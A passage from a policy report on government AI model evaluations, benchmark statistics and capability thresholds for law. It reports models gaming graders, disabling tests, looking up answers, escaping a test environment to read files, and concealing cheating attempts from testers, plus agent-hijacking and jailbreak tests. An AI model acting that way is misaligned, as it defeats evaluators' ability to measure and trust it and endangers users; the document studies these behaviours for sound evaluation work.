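Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model and what safeguards it has. These could fill gaps left by the center, since a developer may describe a government test that the government has not published, but so far they have been a weak substitute. Anthropic's 2024 *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the joint test of Sonnet took place, but that test has a full public report anyway. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments also names the center among the company's outside testers but gives no result.

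Some 2026 documents report findings without identifying the tester. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that "a partner" saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low in severity. OpenAI similarly says that "internal and external jailbreak testing" helped show that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than earlier models. Neither statement is evidence that the center did or did not test the model.

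A developer's mention of a government test would need to include the tester's name, the model version, the state of its safeguards, the budget for each attempt and the score with its error before a reader could use it as evidence for a threshold. Congress could require developers to include these details whenever they cite such a test. Otherwise a company can gain credibility from CAISI's involvement while readers learn only that a test took place.

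### Why these tests cannot show a ceiling

In any capability test, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. The two rounds from 2024 suggest that failures become harder to interpret as models improve. Cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the new Sonnet's success rate on Cybench by less than one percentage point. But o1 kept solving more challenges with more messages, beyond the point where the other models had leveled off.

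In 2026 UK AISI reported the same problem for agents in general. Raising the cap on computing power changed the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A cap written into law for tests could therefore be adequate for one generation of models and too low for the next.

Some behavior may appear only during long use. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying conduct of Claude Mythos Preview emerged when Anthropic monitored its use inside the company. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test in a short time. The institute considers testing before release necessary, but argues that control should not depend mainly on it.

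Comparing each model with those already on the market is also a problem, because it shows only whether that release adds much danger. The new Sonnet's cyber results were mixed. It showed no measurable gain on Cybench, but it solved 82% of the British institute's non-expert tasks in exploiting security flaws, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Ten releases in a row could each add a little danger and together add a great deal. A legal threshold therefore has to be a fixed level, with the same tests repeated over time. Otherwise, small increases could take the whole industry past the level that worried the legislature.

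### Why they come too late to decide coverage

Developers need to know whether a law covers them well before a model is ready for release. Duties to report a training run or protect the model from theft have to begin during training, before the model has a final score. Testing can begin earlier, and Anthropic has given the institutes access at several stages of development. But a score from a half-trained model is weak evidence of how the finished one will perform, and it would still come too late for the developer to plan for those duties.

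A developer can also withhold early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026. The institute therefore lost the chance to influence the model's safeguards before launch.

A legislature could reduce the timing problem by presuming that once one of a developer's models has crossed a capability threshold, the developer's next large model will cross it too. The developer would then have to meet the early duties from the start of training. The 2024 results offer some support for this presumption, since o1 solved every Cybench challenge that o1-preview had solved. But the presumption would miss a new company's first powerful model, so the law would still need a compute threshold or another measure that works before a model exists. The results of a pre-deployment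 test could then determine the duties that begin at release, such as extra safeguards or limits on who may use the model.

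## Public benchmark comparisons of Chinese models

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight (free to download), so CAISI can test them without an agreement with their developers. Its reports on these models also include American models' scores for comparison, so together they are the fullest public series of CAISI's measurements. Legislatures can learn from them how CAISI ranks models and how quickly a score goes out of date, even if they have no interest in China.

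### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published the first report on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking.

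In December CAISI (2025) added Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, and published its scores on eight benchmarks next to those of the earlier models. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
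| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

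The size of the gap depends almost entirely on the test. V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by less than 1 point on MMLU-Pro and by 33.5 points on Cybench. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which fairly describes its hacking scores against GPT-5's. But V3.1 outscored gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the table, on six of the eight tests.

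Two tests of the same skill can also give different results. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. The two models tied on Cybench, but the newer one scored nearly 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. The choice of benchmark in a statute would therefore have determined whether the newer model counted as a large advance in hacking or no advance at all.

A little of GPT-5's lead on Cybench may come from finding answers online. In a post on cheating in agent tests, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge this way, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Three of 40 challenges would account for at most 7.5 points of the lead.

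CAISI also counted downloads, which a capability threshold does not measure. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was more capable than DeepSeek's R1, but people downloaded it only a tenth as often in its first month as they had R1 in its first month.

### Hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may find instructions that an attacker planted there. In agent hijacking, the agent follows them and does something harmful that its user did not ask for.

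CAISI developed its agent hijacking test on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and first published the work in January 2025, under its earlier name. It started from AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. Each test case pairs a harmless user task with a malicious one hidden in data the agent has to read, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that staff added more dangerous malicious tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

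The attack success rate depended heavily on how hard the testers tried. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British testers then designed attacks for this model, developing them on one set of user tasks and measuring them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

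In the DeepSeek report, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A ratio like this is hard to use in a rule without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 84% compared with 7%.

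With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference could help a company choose a model for its customers, but it matters less for a capability threshold, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

To measure censorship, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and checked the answers against Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In the earlier report, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. Government offices might reasonably consider censorship when they buy a chatbot, but it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone break into a network. A threshold for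 dangerous capability should therefore exclude it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of the center's method. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It had committed itself to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the model happened to do badly. There were nine, in five domains:

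| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
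| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All domains | Combined score, with 95% margin | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. Hidden tests then check how much of the new version works. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from a "semi-private" set, which a few outside parties may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond, another CAISI benchmark, is public and consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. V4's 32% score on it is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred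 the results of the rest.

CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes in its setup, it first reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. In the agent tests, every model used the same simple agent program and had the same budget of 1 million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

The weighting accounts for an agent rereading its growing record at every step. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including repeats, counts at another 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 400,000 new ones and read 10 million in total would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just within the smaller budget.

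In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both results could be accurate, because V4's performance relative to other models varied by benchmark. It was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics contests, but trailed it by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, 34 on PortBench and 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

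The two programming tests show why held-out benchmarks are valuable. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 16 on the held-out PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on the public problems or similar ones, or PortBench may require a skill that V4 lacks. One held-out test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a regulator who relied on the public test would have thought V4 was closer to the frontier than it was.

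The Chinese models compared better on cost in the second DeepSeek report than in the first. In 2025 GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI judged close enough in ability and price to compare. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, counting only tasks both models solved.

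Capability tests that give every model the same number of tokens understate what a cheap model offers to someone who can afford many attempts. One simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 at advertised prices, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). An attacker with $85 could run V4 about 71 times.

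CAISI gave no figure for V4's training compute, so its results can't show whether a compute threshold would have covered a model this capable.

### From test scores to a single scale

To describe one model as eight months behind another, CAISI needs a single number for each. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the students are 35 AI models and the questions are the tasks in 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. The probability that a model solves a task is

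p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI's software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio between their odds, so the stronger model has the same multiple of the weaker one's odds on every task. CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 200 points correspond to a threefold difference in odds. GPT-5.5's 1260 is 460 points above V4's 800, which gives

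3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it should succeed 12.5 / 13.5 ≈ 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time on a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on an easier task that V4 solves 90% of the time.

These predictions are for single tasks, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. If V4 had a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 90% chance on each task in the other half, it would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average about 79%. The same gap in ability therefore looks smaller in a benchmark average than on a well-chosen task, and almost disappears on a benchmark both models have nearly mastered.

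A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. V4 was close to the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking, and its overall score of 800 falls between the two. A law about cyberattacks should use a score for hacking alone.

The compromise depends on how CAISI weights the tests. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If only the nine benchmarks in the V4 evaluation are counted, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a fifth of the total, PortBench a tenth, and each mathematics contest only a fifteenth. The three tests on which V4 did worst therefore carry half the weight, though the older benchmarks in the full calculation would change these shares somewhat. Weighting domains equally is sensible, but a developer facing legal duties could argue for a different rule.

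### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which was then six months old. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted for hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

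| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | No result | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

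CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but some of that drop may come from a change in the tests. CAISI added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. To follow a trend, lawmakers need CAISI to keep a common set of tests across reports or rescore the older models on the new set.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% Opus 4.6 scored in the V4 evaluation. As with V4, the gap was much smaller on the public programming test.

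Small choices in the setup also affected the mathematics scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asked the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of the three contests.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how the user framed a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build a working attack on browser software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

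By this time, CAISI was testing for hijacking more systematically, using a private benchmark called HijackEval that places the agent in a simulated office and plants attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. For each model, CAISI picks the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measures it on another, so that an attack that succeeded by chance on the first set does not inflate the result. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but that alone would be weak evidence of security, since custom attacks had raised the success rate against Claude from 11% to 81%. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

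When CAISI tested safeguards, it kept the American developers' extra filters on but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without adding any filters. A user who hosts one of the Chinese models would get it in this form. CAISI acknowledged that results might differ for customers of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online service.

In their July evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI had earlier reported 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9, so the scores differ by almost three standard errors. Kimi K3's position on the combined hacking scale was less certain than the other models' because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

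NIST has since listed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, among the models covered in the center's news. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners helped to evaluate the model during the delay. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive license. Z.ai had no testing agreement with the center, but it still delayed publishing the weights because of a capability assessment. The delay was brief, however, and Z.ai cannot take the weights back.

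Z.ai's own ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3 may not be comparable with CAISI's figures for other models. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai used a different agent program and credited the model with any capability it achieved in any of three revisions. This scoring method can raise a score much as extra attempts do.

### Objections to the reports

Critics of the 2025 report questioned the choice of models. DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week, and Tom's Hardware (2025) called its absence crucial. Any careful test will miss a model released as the testers finish, so the omission is more a reason to check a report's date than a fault in the method. A fairer objection is that "the best U.S. model" meant Opus 4 on some tests and GPT-5 on others. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics contests. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because GPT-5 alone beat V3.1 on all eight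 tests in the December table.

The choice of benchmarks is more open to dispute. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance in 2026, which answers the charge that it selected them after seeing V4's results. The selection could still be biased, since an evaluator may already know that a developer's models are weak at long agent tasks. The best defense of the selection is that hacking and software engineering are closer to the dangers that concern lawmakers than mathematics contests are.

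In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the 2025 report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. Lutnick's statement gave this criticism some support, because he inferred from the test results that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI's measurements did not depend on DeepSeek having bad intentions, since an agent that obeys instructions planted by a criminal endangers its user wherever its developer is based.

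The DeepSeek models were "easier to subvert", but GLM-5.2's results make this a poor generalization about Chinese models, although a supporter quoted by Axios said the evaluation had confirmed it. CAISI's later reports are also some evidence against a simple political bias. CAISI reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival and that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and it left censorship out of the GLM-5.2 assessment. The White House's instruction to study foreign systems still explains why there are few comparable reports on American models.

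Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or HijackEval, so they have to trust CAISI on two of its most important comparisons. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, however, and the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 was even larger there than on PortBench. CAISI also publishes its budgets, agent program and scoring formula. The main conclusion about V4 therefore doesn't rest only on secret tests, although the exact combined score depends on them.

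The Decoder, a technology news site, disputed the impression from the V4 evaluation that the gap between the two countries was widening. It reported that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, and said CAISI probably had a political agenda. The Next Web (2026) cited a much smaller gap from Stanford's *AI Index*, which put China's best model only 2.7% behind America's. A percentage gap means little unless readers know which tests were used, since V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but scored less than half as much on CTF-Archive-Diamond. But the GLM-5.2 results two months later did not support a widening gap either.

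### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Most outside estimates of the lag are a little shorter than CAISI's eight months. UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 only on hacking and found that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. UK AISI considered the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

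The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's figure for V4 is well within that range. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

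That four-month lag may be closer to CAISI's result than it looks. Epoch AI likens the average gap in its index to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found about the same gap for V4, which it scored close to GPT-5 and 460 points below GPT-5.5. The two organizations seem to agree fairly well on how far behind the models were, but they convert that gap into months differently. The conversion is unstable because the frontier advances in jumps. Just after a jump, a model can be far behind the leader in ability and still match the best model from a few months earlier.

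CAISI's scale gives a rough idea of how quickly a legal threshold becomes outdated. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month. At that pace, a frontier model's odds of solving a given task triple every three and a half months. A legal threshold set at GPT-5's level in August 2025 would at first have covered only the strongest models. By the following spring, it would have come close to covering GPT-5.4 mini, a small and inexpensive model that scored 749, with a margin of error reaching almost to 800.

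A threshold at GPT-5.5's level would have stayed selective for longer. But GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so an open-weight Chinese model would match it around December if the lag is eight months, or would have matched it in August if the lag is four. Once that happened, restricting who may use American models above the threshold would no longer keep the capability from anyone who could run the Chinese model. Other duties, such as reporting accidents, would still be useful.

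The lag could also change. UK AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while Kimi K3, released three months later, scored 32%. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and a threshold becomes outdated sooner when models improve faster. If lawmakers want a threshold to separate frontier models from those that anyone can download, someone will have to review it at least every eight months, and perhaps every four. An agency with power to adjust the threshold could keep to that schedule much more easily than a legislature that had to amend a statute each time.

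## How far the measurements can be trusted

A change in the test setup can move a model's score by more than the gap between rival models, as happened with GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Lawmakers who rely on such scores need to know how large the errors can be and whether they make scores too high or too low. NIST has published guidance on this since 2024, mostly in a numbered series: AI 800-1 on misuse risk, AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring after release. In November 2026 it added a separate draft on uplift, SP 2400-801.

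| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Developers should assess and manage the risk that people will misuse their models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Evaluators should set a clear objective, record how they ran the test and qualify their claims | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Evaluators should state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and calculate its error accordingly | Final, February 2026 |
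| AI 800-4 | Nothing specific; it catalogs gaps in the monitoring of released systems | Final, March 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Practices for measuring uplift | Initial public draft, November 2026 |

Three of the five NIST texts are drafts, so a statute that required tests "according to NIST guidance" would tie developers to guidance that NIST may still revise.

### What the guidance asks of developers and testers

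US AISI wrote AI 800-1 to help developers manage the risk of deliberate misuse of their models, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024). The first draft came out on 26 July 2024. NIST's examples of misuse include developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The document covers risk as a whole, not just test scores.

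AI 800-2 is closer to a manual for testers. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software sets a fixed collection of tasks and scores the answers. When NIST released the draft, it acknowledged that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but can be useful when an organization is short of time, expertise or money. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices one by one. Under these practices, an evaluator should define the objective, choose benchmarks that suit it, design and debug the test, quantify the uncertainty, share the details and make only qualified claims. Such checks should catch mistakes like the two conflicting values that the British and American institutes published for o1.

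The draft says that a statistical analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", so a published error bar can leave out some of the largest errors. It also says that high-stakes assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behavior. For a misuse threshold, the relevant figure is usually the best performance a determined person could get, which an average will understate.

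Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and it also seems to still be a draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since issued a best-practice document that refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for help with testing agents, but it puts the interpretation of results out of scope (NAAIMES, 2026). Legislators would have to look elsewhere for help deciding what a score means for a threshold.

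### One score, two error bars

AI 800-3 addresses a narrower problem, how to calculate the error in a score. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The same average score may be the best estimate of both, but the error bars differ.

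GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test in several of CAISI's reports, has 198 questions, according to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 132 easier questions correctly and a 35% chance on each of the 66 harder ones. Its average is 75%. A measured score can differ from this because the model does not always give the same answer to the same question. The variance from this source, averaged over the questions, is

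(132 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 66 × 0.35 × 0.65) / 198 = 0.1075.

A different set of 198 questions might also have contained more hard ones, or fewer. The variance of the success rates between questions is

(132 × 0.20² + 66 × 0.40²) / 198 = 0.08.

If the tester asks each question k times, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(0.1075 / (198 × k))

generalized accuracy: √(0.08 / 198 + 0.1075 / (198 × k)).

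Multiplying each by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

| Attempts at each question | Margin for these 198 questions | Margin for all questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.6 points | ± 6.0 points |
| 5 | ± 2.0 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 20 | ± 1.0 point | ± 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 3.9 points |

Suppose the legal threshold is 72% and the tester measures a score of 75% after five attempts at each question. The model is above the threshold on these 198 questions, because the interval runs from 73% to 77%. For similar science questions in general, the interval runs from about 71% to 79%, so the tester can't be confident that the model is above the threshold. Further attempts at the same questions would barely narrow that wider interval. The tester would need more than 430 questions to reduce its margin to 3 points.

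A law should normally use the wider margin, because legislators care about an ability rather than 198 particular questions. The center has already used it at least once. The two institutes gave a standard error of 8.0 points for o1's 45% score on Cybench, which matches √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39). That formula treats the 40 challenges as a random sample of all such challenges and divides by 39 instead of 40, a standard correction for small samples.

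However, benchmark builders rarely choose their questions at random. Cybench's questions came from four competitions. If those competitions happened to favor skills that AI models have, neither margin of error would include the resulting bias, so the wider margin is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

NIST also tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate question difficulty and AI model ability together, much as CAISI's item-response scale does. On results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower error bars, though it relies on more assumptions. It also showed that the difficulty ratings GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for AI models. A threshold defined by human labels, such as "expert-level questions", might therefore not pick out the questions that separate strong AI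 models from weak ones.

An average can also hide how consistent a model is. If one model always solves the same 50 of 100 hacking tasks and another has a 50% chance on every task, both average 50%. With five attempts per task, the first still solves 50, while the second solves about 97 (1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97). The Princeton researchers, who ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs, found that agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail on another under identical conditions. They urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, mainly because erratic agents serve customers badly. But an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked may find an erratic agent more useful than a consistent one with the same average, so a law about misuse should require the success rate over several attempts.

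### Models that cheat on tests

All these calculations assume that a correct answer reflects the skill being tested. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records for cases where it did not. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong.

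Sometimes a model finds the answer instead of working it out, which CAISI calls solution contamination. It can also satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, which CAISI calls grader gaming. On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success.

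Transcripts of agent tests are often too long for staff to read in full, so CAISI built a tool in which several AI models review each transcript and flag suspicious solutions. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers did better when staff gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Staff refined the instructions by studying cases on which the reviewers disagreed. People then checked every successful case in the published results. The tool may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds:

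| Benchmark | What the models did | Transcripts solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Loopholes have a negligible effect on SWE-bench Verified scores. The worst case was o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests, raising its score by one percentage point. CVE-Bench is more of a concern. The study covered only 15 of its tasks, so a model that always used a loophole on one of them would gain nearly 7 points. Several models found the same loopholes, including Opus 4, which had the highest CVE-Bench score in CAISI's 2025 comparison with DeepSeek. Its lead over GPT-5 was only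 1.1 points, which could easily have come from a loophole.

Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that uses the intended method gets a lower score than an equally able model that cheats. A developer could face legal duties because its model was better at finding flaws in the test.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked for guessing on Cybench had tried at least once to guess the hidden string without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating on hacking challenges attempted it, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models' answers did not reliably disclose the attempts when testers asked about them, and the reasoning the models wrote out before acting often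 did not mention them. Testers therefore have to examine the commands a model runs as well as its explanations.

CAISI changed its tests in response. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions because some had been unclear. The old CVE-Bench prompt, for instance, left out the requirement that models use the specified flaw.

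Such restrictions can make a test less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. CAISI accepts that full access may be the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum capability on some tasks. A legislature may not care whether a model found an attack method by searching or by reasoning, if the same search would work against a real target. Looking up the answer to a published puzzle is different, because real targets don't have published walkthroughs.

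CAISI also found, by reading other evaluators' transcripts, that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly say which setting to use. A law that names a benchmark would therefore have to specify whether models get internet access, as well as the number of attempts.

### Leaked questions and NIST's new platform

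A model's training data can also include a test's answers. Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks like those in a 100-task benchmark, but its training data included the answers to 20 of the 100. If it recalls all 20, it will score about 60%. Keeping the model offline during the test would not prevent this. If the model does have internet access, looking up answers can raise its score further. When Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *Background* to the cheating study.

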